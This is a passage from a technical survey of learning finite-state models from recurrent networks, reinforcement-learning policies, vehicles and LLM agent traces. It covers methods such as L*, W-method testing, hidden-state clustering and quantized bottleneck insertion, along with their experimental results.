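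With the precautions in place, the method worked well on networks that had learned their task. The Tomita grammars are seven small languages over 0 and 1, a standard benchmark since 1982, and none needs more than five states. The program extracted the correct machine for each in under a second. The researchers also trained 180 networks on random languages with five or ten states. In every setting where the networks had perfect test scores, the extracted machines matched them on all sampled words, including words of 1,000 symbols. The interval method was given 500 seconds on the same networks instead of 30, and it produced machines with up to about 100,000 states. Many of these machines lacked the transitions needed to process long words.

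### Random words

Also in 2018, Mayr and Yovine published a simpler substitute. They drew random words and accepted the hypothesis if its output matched the network's on all of them. This needs no access to hidden states, so it works on any architecture. With enough words, it also gives a statistical bound on the error over the distribution they were drawn from.

Weiss and colleagues also recovered all seven Tomita grammars with random sampling, in about ten seconds each, but the method did badly on balanced parentheses. The alphabet of this language is the two parentheses and the letters a to z, and a sequence belongs to the language if every parenthesis has a partner. No DFA can recognize the whole language, because the nesting can be arbitrarily deep, but a DFA can be correct up to some depth. Uniformly random words almost never contain deep, correctly closed nesting. In 400 seconds, random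 sampling produced machines correct to depths of two and three for two networks, while the search through hidden states reached depth eight for both.

That search also showed that one of the networks had not learned the language. The network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training samples correctly, but it accepted an unbalanced sequence that the search found as a counterexample. Another network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, had a perfect score on 40,000 training samples and 2,000 test samples. The search found that it also accepted "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which contains an @ sign, and took no more than four seconds to find each one. Random sampling found no counterexample of its own in 400 seconds.

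The email experiment failed as an extraction, however. The last machine that L\* proposed before time ran out had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training set was close to chance. L\* does not allow for noise, so it adds states to reproduce every irregularity in a badly trained network, and the table soon grows too large to fill.

### The W-method

Software testers have a similar problem when they need to know whether a program they can't look inside matches its specification. The W-method, which *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) credits to Chow and Vasilevskii, produces a finite list of tests that settles the question, provided that the program doesn't have too many states. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, write the list as

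$$T = P \cdot I^{\le k+1} \cdot W$$

Here $P$ contains a sequence leading to each state of the hypothesis, $I^{\le k+1}$ contains every sequence of at most $k+1$ input symbols, and $W$ contains sequences that distinguish the hypothesis's states. Each test joins one element from each set. If the real system has at most $k$ more states than the hypothesis and passes every test, the two are equivalent on all inputs.

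For the two-state thermostat hypothesis, $P$ is {ε, c}, and $W$ needs only the empty sequence because the output already distinguishes the two states. The thermostat with the timer has four extra states. With $k = 4$, the suite contains 607 distinct words, including c followed by mmmmm, which reveals the timer. With $k = 3$, the suite contains 202 words, and none of them reveals the timer.

*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the number of tests as $O(n^2 |I|^{k+1})$ for a hypothesis with $n$ states, and describes the step responsible for the exponential factor as unavoidable. For a two-state hypothesis like the one above, the suite grows as follows:

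| Extra states allowed | Words with 3 input symbols | Words with 20 input symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 607 | about 6.6 million |
| 10 | 442,867 | about 400 trillion |

The bound on the number of states is also a problem, because, as *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) notes, it is hard to estimate in practice. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, points out that even a specification with ten states doesn't help much, because bugs in the implementation can add more. A trained network has no such specification. If its hidden state consists of fifty 32-bit numbers, it has at most $2^{1600}$ states, but this bound is too large to be useful.

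Kruger and colleagues reduce the number of tests by leaving out inputs that seem irrelevant. In their example, a vending machine has a button for tea but never dispenses any. Dropping two inputs that change nothing in the current hypothesis reduces the test suite from 112 tests to 12. This shortcut would be a mistake on the thermostat, because it would drop "middle", which changes no state in the two-state hypothesis but runs the timer. Kruger and colleagues recognize that reduced suites can miss counterexamples, so they mix several suites and use more tests from those that have already produced counterexamples.

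### Testing guided by the hypothesis

Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, used tests structured like the W-method's but without its guarantee. Each test reaches a known state of the hypothesis, applies random inputs, and ends with a sequence that distinguishes states. Like Mayr and Yovine's method, this treats the network as a black box, but its random inputs start from states that L\* has already discovered instead of always from the initial state.

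They compared three substitutes for the equivalence query: the original program by Weiss and colleagues, random sampling with a statistical guarantee, and their own tests. All three used L\* on networks that had perfect scores on their training and test sets, with a limit of 500 seconds. Muškardin's thesis lists the sizes of the extracted machines for the Tomita grammars:

| Tomita grammar | States in the smallest correct DFA | Search through hidden states | Random sampling | Guided tests |
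|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

For every grammar except 4, guided testing showed that the network had not learned the language exactly, despite its perfect score. In most of these cases, the search through hidden states had stopped at or near the correct machine for the language, which did not match what the network had learned. It also stopped too early on grammar 7, with two states for a language that needs five.

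In a separate run on grammar 3, both black-box methods reached the correct five-state machine in their third round. Random sampling then needed 33,929 tests to find a word on which the network deviated from that machine, while guided testing needed 1,428. Guided testing needed between four and 124 tests to find each later counterexample. Once the hypothesis includes the first deviation, later tests can start from the extra states it revealed. Random sampling stopped at 46 states, and by then the guided hypotheses had grown to 431 states.

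On balanced parentheses, the search through hidden states found only the counterexamples "))" and "(())" before it accepted a machine. The same method had reached depth eight in experiments by Weiss and colleagues. The networks were different, and Muškardin's were trained on data with nesting to a fixed depth, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that success depends heavily on how a network arranges its hidden states. Guided tests refuted the accepted machine within five seconds. They also refuted a machine that random sampling had accepted, taking about 166 tests on average. The sampling parameters were meant to ensure, with 99% confidence, an error of at most one in a thousand, but only on uniformly random words, and the guided tests weren't uniformly random.

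Muškardin also tried tests that favor inputs leading to a new state of the hypothesis. These suit parentheses, because letters never change the nesting depth, and finding counterexamples took 14 tests or fewer. The same setting would be a poor choice for the thermostat, because exposing its timer requires staying in one state. If 80% of inputs lead to a new state, a six-symbol test exposes the timer once in 125,000 tries, compared with once in 729 for random words.

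L\* separates two prefixes only if the network gives different outputs on some continuation, so the 3,945 states for grammar 3 prove that the network distinguishes at least 3,945 groups of histories. No five-state machine can describe it exactly. Muškardin takes the largest machine to be the most accurate because every counterexample adds states, but a larger machine doesn't necessarily agree with the network more often, especially when a time limit has interrupted the learning. The email machine had 134 states and was barely better than guessing. An analyst also couldn't name 3,945 states, whereas the five-state machine is easy to read and was wrong so rarely that random testing needed tens of thousands of words to find an error.

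A learner can avoid extracting thousands of irrelevant states by looking only for errors that affect a particular question. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* does this by letting the property to be checked guide the learning, instead of first extracting a machine and then checking it. A learner can also stop early. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in their entry to a competition on extracting simple models from neural networks, point out that the learning algorithm KV needs $n$ rounds to build a DFA with $n$ states. L\* needs fewer rounds but can add several states in each, so KV offers more places to stop when no DFA can capture the network's behavior.

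### Newer learners and numerical inputs

By 2022, L\* itself was rarely the obstacle on small languages, and the result depended largely on the choice of tests. Learners developed after L\* mostly make better use of the answers to their queries. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduced L#, which stores answers in a tree instead of a table. It treats two states as different only when it has a sequence that distinguishes them, and it has the same asymptotic query complexity as the best earlier algorithms.

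*An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) extends L# so that the teacher can answer "don't care". On some industrial benchmarks, the algorithm ran up to a hundred times faster than an earlier learner for the same kind of problem. For a controller in a closed loop, an analyst could answer "don't care" to any sequence that the loop never produces, such as one in which "cold" directly follows "hot", and might get a smaller machine. But the machine's outputs would then be arbitrary on exactly the sequences that a faulty sensor might produce. The algorithm also still needs someone to supply counterexamples, so it doesn't remove the difficulty with the timer.

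*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (Da Silva and Yovine, 2026) extends black-box extraction to nested languages such as balanced parentheses, which DFAs can't fully describe. The method uses random sampling for the equivalence query and is applied to transformers. An earlier method for recurrent networks recorded "reject" for every badly nested sequence without running the network on it. Da Silva and Yovine run the network on these sequences too. For one transformer trained on balanced brackets, this increased the extracted automaton from 2 states to 53, because the transformer accepted some badly nested sequences.

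All these methods assume a finite alphabet, but a controller's inputs are usually numbers. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, put ranges of numbers on the transitions instead of symbols. Their method learns from recorded runs of the network, including the hidden states, rather than from queries. It arranges the runs in a tree that branches whenever the inputs fall into different ranges. It then merges states that both accept or both reject and have similar hidden states, widening the range on each transition to cover all the recorded inputs for that transition.

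The analyst still has to choose an initial division of the inputs into ranges, but can use the recordings to detect a division that is too coarse. If two runs pass through the same sequence of ranges but end with different outputs, no deterministic machine over those ranges can reproduce both. The analyst would discover that dividing the thermostat's readings at 20 degrees is a mistake, as long as the recordings include two such runs.

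Slimi and colleagues tested the method on versions of the Tomita grammars that use numbers from −10 to 10 instead of symbols. The extracted machines had at most four states and agreed with the networks on every test. These are easy cases, because each language depends only on whether a number is negative. The method guarantees that the machine accepts every recorded sequence the network accepted, but the machine may also accept sequences the network rejects. If there are too few recordings, it may also reject sequences the network accepts. If the room never stayed in the middle band for five readings, the recording would contain no evidence of the timer.

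## Learning models of whole AI-enabled systems through automated tests

Querying the thermostat network only meant feeding it a temperature for each symbol. A vehicle with a network inside it is harder to query, because the learner can only operate the controls, arrange the surroundings and observe what the vehicle does, and each query takes seconds or minutes of real or simulated driving. The learning algorithms can stay the same, but they work with symbols and the vehicle works with signals, so engineers put a layer of software called a test harness between the two.

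### The test harness

A platoon is a line of vehicles in which a person drives the first and the others follow automatically at a set distance. *Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems* (2019) recounts how Meinke analyzed platoons with learning-based testing, which learns a model of a system from tests and uses the model to look for faults. The harness for his simulated platoon has 21 input symbols: one for no pedal, ten for degrees of acceleration and ten for degrees of braking. It turns each symbol into a pedal position for the lead vehicle and holds that position for five simulated seconds. Then it measures the gaps between vehicles and reports each one as "too close", "good" or "too far".

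At 110 km/h a vehicle covers about 150 meters in five seconds. If a gap becomes dangerous and recovers within that time, the learned model won't show it, because the harness measures only at the end. A shorter sampling period would catch it, but each maneuver would take more symbols to describe, and the model would need more states.

The harness also has to reset the system, because L\* assumes that every query starts from the same state. Restarting a simulator is easy, but with a real car somebody has to restore the position, the speed and the software's entire internal state. If the reset misses anything, the learner records answers that partly depend on the previous test.

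L\* stores one answer in each cell of its table, so it can't handle a test whose result varies between runs. Meinke's simulator avoids this variation by running all its components in lockstep. On real hardware, a harness can repeat each test and keep the majority answer, but voting removes rare behavior along with noise. If a car brakes for no reason in 5% of the runs of some test, five repetitions will all miss the braking 77% of the time, and the majority answer will record it in about one of every 860 sets of five runs.

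### Which modes an alphabet can reveal

Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning*, give a small example of a symbol that is too coarse. A system has one numerical input, and the harness labels values below 40 "low", values from 40 to 60 "medium" and higher values "high". In one recorded run the input goes from 35 to 47 and the system enters state 1. In another it goes from 35 to 52 and the system enters state 3. Both runs are recorded as "low, medium" but end in different states, the same contradiction that comes from dividing the thermostat's readings at 20 degrees. Splitting "medium" at 48 removes the contradiction.

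Many harnesses send one fixed value for each symbol, so no contradiction appears. If this one always sent 47 for "medium", every answer would be consistent and L\* would finish normally, but the learned machine would have no state 3. Finishing without contradictions is therefore not evidence that the alphabet is fine enough.

Ayoughi and colleagues choose the boundaries with decision trees, which split inputs at the values that best predict the system's reported state. For a commercial system that detects network attacks, the trees divided the number of traffic flows at values such as 454 and 3,500. Under one kind of attack, a five-symbol alphabet built this way gave a machine with 3 states. An alphabet of five equal-width intervals gave a machine with 290 states, because the boundaries fell in the wrong places and the learner had to add states that track history to account for the resulting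 differences.

They also applied the method to a simulated aircraft autopilot, sampled once a second. In one comparison, dividing the throttle values into equal intervals produced only one symbol, and the learned machine had 178 states and 178 transitions. With one symbol and one transition out of each state, the machine's state depends only on how many seconds have passed, whatever the pilot does with the throttle.

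Decision trees learn from labels, and here the labels are states that the system already reports. For the autopilot, they record whether the aircraft meets an altitude requirement, not which flight mode is active. An implicit mode has no label, so an analyst could use the controller's actions as labels instead, but would then miss any boundary that affects only later actions.

### A lane-change module

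Selvaraj, Farooqui and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Learning Formal Models*, tried active learning on code under development at Zenseact, a company that makes driving software. The code was a module that tracks the modes during an automated lane change. It was a good trial because the module contains no neural network and engineers had written it by hand in MATLAB with seven states, so the researchers knew roughly what the learned model should look like.

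The module relies on ten calls to functions elsewhere in the software, which the harness replaces with ten yes-or-no inputs that the learner can set. A request signal takes one of three values (no request, left or right), which gives $2^{10} \times 3 = 3{,}072$ input symbols. The extended account, *Automatically Learning Formal Models from Autonomous Driving Software* (2022), reports that the researchers discarded half the symbols because no state responded to them. In the longest experiment, L\* had made about 500,000 membership queries after 13 hours and had a hypothesis with 8 states, but it ran out of memory before finishing. A different implementation of L\* also ran out of memory.

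Combining inputs that mattered only in the same state reduced the alphabet to 192 symbols, but L\* still failed. The researchers then studied the decision logic and found that it used only four combinations of the six remaining yes-or-no inputs. This reduced the alphabet to 12 symbols, and L\* succeeded. They could find these combinations because the code was readable, but nobody can find such combinations by reading a neural network's weights.

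A learner that could read and set the module's variables handled all 1,536 symbols in 68 seconds. It could return to a state without replaying a long sequence. Its machine had 37 states, which shrank to 6 after merging those with the same future behavior. The smaller machine combined two of the seven designed states, one of which was the state for a finished lane change. If the driver's display distinguishes those two states, the harness must include the display in its outputs, or the learned machine will lack a mode that the driver can see. The learned model reproduced a bug that the developers already knew about.

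### The query budget

A rough estimate of testing time shows when learning a complete model is realistic. Suppose a system has 50 states and 20 input symbols. The table for L\* needs a row for each state and one for each state followed by each symbol, so $50 + 50 \times 20 = 1{,}050$ rows. It may need up to 50 columns to tell the states apart. With 50 columns, the table has 52,500 cells, and filling each cell takes one run. At ten seconds a run, the table takes about six days.

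This assumes that the learner adds only the rows it needs. Angluin's version adds every prefix of every counterexample. The formula in the lane-change study then puts the worst-case number of runs at the number of symbols times the cube of the number of states. For this system that is 2.5 million runs, which would take more than nine months.

Neither figure includes the search for counterexamples. If five suffixes are enough to distinguish the states, a W-method suite that allows for one extra state has about 100,000 tests and takes nearly twelve days. Allowing for two extra states takes about 230 days. Repeating every test five times to settle disagreements multiplies all these figures by five.

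*LearnLib 10 Years Later* (2025), a paper on a widely used library of learning algorithms, identifies the system's speed in answering queries as a typical bottleneck. If the system is a simulation, running several copies in parallel helps. The platoon study ran 21 simulators at once, which would cut the six days to about seven hours. Stored logs can also supply the answers. Laumen and colleagues describe an algorithm that searches a database for recorded runs with a given beginning, although its developers tested it only on artificial data. Neither approach is possible for a company with one prototype car and no logs.

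### Finding faults with a poor model

Learning-based testing looks for faults while the learned model is still incomplete. A model checker searches the current hypothesis for a sequence that breaks a requirement, and the harness runs that sequence on the real system. If the system misbehaves as predicted, the fault is real, even if the rest of the model is inaccurate. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious and the run gives the learner new data. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) reviews 52 papers on this approach and its foundations, and lists several case studies by Khosrowjerdi and Meinke.

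The platoon study is an extreme example. Meinke deliberately degraded the program that keeps the vehicles apart by replacing its smooth response curves with straight-line approximations. The requirement was that every gap always be "good". For six vehicles, the harness ran 1.5 million tests in 20 hours and 25 minutes, equivalent to more than 22,000 hours of driving. The resulting model had 64,671 states, but its output was identical to the simulator's on only 6% of the random input sequences Meinke used to compare them.

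Even so, a model checker needed just 32 seconds to find both kinds of fault in it. Vehicles were too far apart in 77% of the states and too close in 101 states, mainly at a standstill. The faults also appeared in the simulator when the harness ran the corresponding tests. A smaller model of a two-vehicle platoon revealed only the "too far" fault. A model this incomplete can help find faults but can't show that there are none.

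Ayoughi and colleagues treat predicted faults differently because they learn from recordings. If the learned machine violates a requirement, they check whether any recorded run does too. If none does, they attribute the violation to merging states and report the requirement as satisfied. This is correct for the recordings, but the predicted violation may still occur in the system. If the system is available, running the predicted sequence on it is a better test.

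Learned models can also improve the training data for other models. *Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems* used automata learning and model-based testing to generate platoon runs, then trained recurrent networks on them to predict crashes. These networks had one fifth the classification error of networks trained on randomly generated runs.

### Chance and time

If a system is random, repeating tests and voting on the results will misdescribe it. A Markov decision process can represent the randomness, because it is a finite-state machine in which each action can lead to several next states, each with its own probability. The learning algorithm Alergia and its variants build such machines from recorded runs. They arrange the runs in a tree and merge two nodes when a statistical test finds no difference in what follows them.

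Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, used this approach for agents trained by reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft. They start from runs of an existing agent. If there are many measurements, they keep the combinations that best predict the agent's actions. They then cluster similar situations and learn a Markov decision process that uses the clusters as symbols. A model checker computes which actions give the best chance of success. The researchers try those actions in the simulator and use the new runs to improve the model. On the landing task, policies computed from the model scored at least as well as deep reinforcement learning.

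With such a model, an analyst can compare agents by calculating how likely each agent's chosen action is to lead to success. The published version, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), lists this kind of comparison, called differential testing, among its subjects. By contrast, *Learning from the Test* (2026) tests trained agents as black boxes but assumes both the agent and its environment are deterministic. The states that Tappler and colleagues learn are situations in the environment, so an analyst would still have to identify the agent's modes separately.

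Estimating probabilities takes more data. An estimate of 30% from 20 observations has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Probabilities can also hide a poorly chosen alphabet. In the example with the coarse "medium" symbol, a deterministic learner runs into a contradiction, but a stochastic learner can produce a model in which "medium" leads to state 1 half the time and to state 3 the other half. The mode then looks random, although it has a definite cause.

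Time causes a different problem, because a plain finite-state model needs extra states to count it. Suppose the thermostat with a timer switches off after five minutes in the middle band. With one reading a minute, it needs six states. With one reading a second, it needs 301, nearly all of them just for counting. A timed automaton replaces the counting states with a clock that transitions can test and reset, so two states are enough. But the learner has to work out which events reset the clock and which clock values matter. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) gave every step the same 50-millisecond delay when they learned a model of a simulated human driver in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*. Hybrid automata, like Henzinger's model of a thermostat and its room, are harder still. Tappler and colleagues note that most questions about them are undecidable, meaning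 no algorithm can answer them in every case.

### Agents built on language models

An agent built on a large language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a search function or a code editor. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) points out that nobody can query an agent thousands of times while it is operating live software, so its method learns from two to ten recorded runs instead.

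In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built finite-state machines from twelve public collections of agent runs. Each symbol is a type of action or message, and the current state is the last symbol. Each machine therefore has one more state than it has symbols, and the machines had between 7 and 43 states. Scores for detecting failures, based on these machines, ranked a failing run above a successful one up to 94% of the time, depending on the collection.

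Models that use only the last action as the state are less suitable for finding modes. If an agent searches, edits a file and searches again, both searches are the same state, even if the agent behaves differently after the edit. On one collection this method gave 25 states, while Alergia, which can assign two such searches to different states, gave 45, so the last action probably doesn't capture everything that affects what an agent does next.

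One machine built from the runs of four language models allowed every step each model took on a set of customer-service tasks. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the pattern of behavior more than the language model does. The shared machine is limited evidence for this, because two models can take the same permitted steps with very different frequencies. The method's machines are still selective. On the collections they tested, the machines rejected at least 99.9% of real runs whose steps had been shuffled.

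In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) used a language model to create the alphabet. The model reads the recorded runs, proposes categories for actions and results, merges categories that mean the same thing and labels every step. Alergia then learns a Markov chain, a machine with probabilities but no separate choice of action. They applied this method to an agent that tests computer security, with 20 runs on each of 12 practice machines. In one task, the chain showed that after finding a weakness, the agent exploited it immediately 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring, a pattern that is hard to see in a single run. The alphabet matters as much here as it does for numerical inputs, but an engineer can inspect a numerical boundary, such as 454 traffic flows, more easily than a language model's judgment that two commands mean the same thing.

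## Grouping the hidden states of recurrent networks and policies

Queries use only a network's inputs and outputs, but an analyst who has a copy of a recurrent network can also read its hidden state after every step and group those vectors. In the usual method, as Marzouk describes it, the analyst runs the network on many sequences, saves the hidden vectors, and divides them into groups, each of which becomes one state. For each group and input symbol, the analyst records which group the network enters next. A minimization algorithm then merges states that give the same outputs on every continuation.

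The oldest way to form the groups is the grid of equal intervals that Giles and colleagues used. There is no rule for choosing the grid's resolution, so researchers try several. The most popular alternative is k-means, which places $k$ centers among the saved vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Researchers usually recommend choosing a larger $k$ than needed and letting minimization merge the extra groups.

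The thermostat with the timer shows why a larger $k$ is safer. Suppose its network stores "on" and "off" in one unit, as 1 and −1, and counts "middle" readings in a second unit that rises by 0.02 each time. With $k = 2$, k-means separates "on" from "off" and puts all five counts in the "on" group. A "middle" reading then usually leads from the "on" group back to itself, and occasionally to "off". When transitions conflict like this, extraction programs commonly keep the more frequent one. Here at least four in five stay in "on", so the timer disappears, and the result is the same wrong two-state machine that L\* first proposed. Minimization can't repair this because it only merges states.

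Voting over transitions deletes rare behavior, as voting over repeated tests does. The analyst is looking for transitions such as an indirect mode change that happens on one visit in a hundred, so it is safer to keep both the common and the rare transition.

Marzouk compared k-means, the grid, and the search by Weiss and colleagues on the Tomita grammars, using networks with 50 to 150 hidden units. The search was the fastest and most accurate. The grid did poorly, and on the larger networks it also took too long.

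### When the groups are real

Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, argued that these methods can return finite-state machines that are illusions. He blamed sensitivity to initial conditions, where tiny differences in the hidden state grow, and the discrete measurements through which the analyst observes a continuous process. A rule for a single number $x$ between 0 and 1 illustrates both:

$$x_{t+1} = 2\max(0, x_t) - 4\max(0, x_t - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

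A recurrent network with two units can compute the rule that takes $x$ to $2x$ up to one half and to $2(1 - x)$ above it, so 0.3 goes to 0.6 and 0.6 goes to 0.8. Small differences double at almost every step, so two values that start a millionth apart are usually far apart after 20 steps.

Cutting the range into halves gives two states, each of which can lead to itself or the other. If the range is cut into thirds instead, the middle third always leads to the top third, and the top third never leads to itself (ignoring the exact boundaries). Both descriptions are correct, but the first looks like random switching and the second looks like a designed sequence of modes. Finer cuts don't produce a deterministic machine, because every cell still has two possible successors with 4, 8 or 1,024 equal cells.

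Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that if a recurrent network performs a finite-state computation, its state space must mimic the states of the smallest finite-state machine for that computation. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (DTRNN is short for discrete-time recurrent neural network) describes this geometrically, saying that for the computation to be robust, the hidden vectors must lie in non-overlapping closed sets with nonempty interiors.

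The original thermostat meets this condition if it only receives readings of 18, 20 and 22. A reading of 20 moves any $h$ between 0.5 and 1.5 to almost exactly 1, so an error of up to 0.5 in $h$ at every step never turns the heater off. The folding rule can't meet the condition because it enlarges errors.

Noise makes finite machines more plausible as descriptions of recurrent networks. Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved that arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce the power of discrete-time analog systems to that of finite automata. Casey had already drawn a similar corollary for recurrent networks, but had to publish a correction to its proof.

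But Casey's result assumes the network already computes an automaton robustly, and a trained network may not. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that learn languages no finite automaton can process. Clustering the hidden states of such a network would still produce a finite automaton. Visible clusters alone are also weak evidence that a network computes an automaton, since the recorded runs may have missed hidden states where two clusters meet.

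Marzouk suggests that clustering often works because trained networks are smooth. Suppose one update never multiplies the distance between two hidden vectors by more than $L$. If $L$ is small, vectors in the same group tend to stay together, but if $L$ is below 1, the hidden vectors from all histories converge and the network retains no lasting memory. A network with lasting memory therefore has to pull vectors together within each group while keeping the groups apart.

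### How states merge during training

These groups form during training. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) observed this in a network with 100 hidden units that learned to report whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s, a task that requires two states. They trained it on all strings of up to 10 symbols. At each stage of training, they extracted a machine by treating every distinct hidden vector as a state.

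The machine began with few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string (a full tree of that depth has 2,047 states), so the network had in effect memorized the answers. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged that every transition led to an existing state, the network suddenly gave correct answers on long strings too, including strings of 10,000 symbols.

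Nothing in the training objective rewards performance on longer strings. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by the fact that a network's output varies smoothly with its hidden vector. If two strings need the same answer and only one has it, moving the other's vector closer is a quick way to reduce the error. Their simplified theory allows two strings to merge only if they require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data, and only if

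$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}$$

Here $C$ is a constant for the architecture, $N$ is the number of shared continuations in the data, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation and $m$ is the length of the shorter string. $G$ is below 1 and measures the size of the initial weights. Merging therefore requires enough data, small initial weights and fairly long strings. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs merged, and all agreed on every future output.

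When trained on too little data or initialized with large weights, the network fitted its training set but scored at chance on strings of 100 symbols. Clustering that network's hidden states would still produce a finite-state machine. Even the successful network had many duplicate states, which minimization reduced to the expected two.

The theory also implies that a network can lose a distinction during training, before any extraction begins. If no training run keeps the thermostat in the middle band for five readings, the hidden states for different counts can merge, and the network then has no timer. Van Rossem and Saxe caution that an automaton may describe a network incompletely when the data are continuous, as they usually are for a controller.

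### Rounding a policy's memory

A policy's observations are often images, so the analyst has to group the observations as well as the hidden states. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Greydanus and Fern do both by inserting small rounding networks into the policy, a technique they call quantized bottleneck insertion.

The rounding networks are autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a middle layer. In these autoencoders, each unit of the middle layer rounds its value to −1, 0 or 1. An ordinary tanh unit is steep around zero and so rarely settles there, which would leave the middle value unused. Koul and colleagues replaced it with a function that is flat at zero:

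$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

Rounding also blocks training, because a tiny change in the input normally leaves the rounded value unchanged, so there is no way to tell which way to adjust. The standard solution is to round when computing the output but ignore the rounding when computing the corrections.

One autoencoder learns to reproduce the hidden vectors from recorded games, and another learns to reproduce the features that the policy computes from each image. The researchers then insert both into the policy. The policy's entire memory now passes through a string of values that are each −1, 0 or 1, so it has finitely many memory states. Reconstruction errors can lower the score. When they do, the researchers train the modified policy further to match the original's action probabilities, which proved more stable than copying its chosen actions.

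The machine is built from a transition table whose rows are all the memory strings that occur when the modified policy runs, and whose columns are all the observation strings. Each recorded step fills in one entry. Minimization then merges rows, as well as observations that have the same effect in every row.

They first tested the method on "mode counter" tasks, for which they knew the minimal machine. In these tasks, the environment moves among four modes that the policy can't observe directly, and the policy has to name the current one. Depending on the task, it can do this from the current observation, by counting steps, or by combining the two. The method recovered the exact minimal machine in 11 of 12 settings. In the twelfth, the policy was 98% accurate and the machine had 50 states instead of 10.

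For six Atari games, Koul and colleagues had no correct answer to compare with, only scores. The ranges in this table cover four sizes of autoencoder:

| Game | Score of original policy | Score of machine | States before minimization | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
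| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

An autoencoder with 64 three-valued units can produce about $3 \times 10^{30}$ strings, but the Pong policy used fewer than 400. The Bowling machine has a single observation symbol, so the policy ignores the screen. It plays an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop. Koul and colleagues point out that this isn't obvious from watching it play.

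In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first wall of bricks. The original policy did so, but the rounded policy waited until the game timed out. Koul and colleagues traced the losses in Breakout and Space Invaders to poor reconstruction in rare parts of the game. They had already added random actions to the recorded games to make the data more varied.

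The researchers noticed the missing transition in Breakout because it cut the score by about half. A missing response to an overspeed warning might barely lower average performance, so it could go unnoticed.

### Two explanations of Pong

The transition table for one of the Pong policies has 380 rows and 374 columns, or 142,120 entries. Most are empty because the games are deterministic, so repeated play produces mostly the same transitions. The minimization algorithm was designed for tables with gaps and can fill them in whatever way lets more states merge. Many transitions in the minimized machine may therefore not correspond to anything the network has done.

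Danesh and colleagues raise a different objection in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They found that minimization merges situations that look unrelated to a person, because the only requirement is that the merged machine still produces the right actions. One state of the small Pong machine covered frames from quite different moments of play, and they couldn't say what the state was for.

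They solve this by leaving the machine unminimized and simplifying the drawing. A chain of states with no choices becomes a single arrow labeled with its length. Parallel arrows between the same two states become one, and loops that the policy always leaves at the same point become part of the chain. The remaining states are the decision points, where the policy can go different ways depending on what it observes. One Bowling machine had 630 states but only five decision points.

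To find what a decision depends on, they take two images that lead to different branches and compute how much each pixel contributes to the difference between the resulting codes. For Pong, the images at the single decision point were almost identical. The ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the policy played a different loop in each case.

They suspected that the choice didn't matter, so they removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and kept each removal that preserved the score. A single loop was enough to score the full 21 points. In all seven Atari games they studied, this pruning removed every decision point, including 102 in one Space Invaders machine. The pruned machines play a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what is on the screen.

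Koul and colleagues had concluded that their Pong policy needs no memory, because the current image determines the action. The pruned machine of Danesh and colleagues instead chooses each action from the time alone. Both machines score 21. In a deterministic game, nearly every moment has its own image (one of the Pong machines had 383 states and 369 observations), so the actions can be listed by either image or time. Neither list predicts what the policy would do if the ball came from somewhere new.

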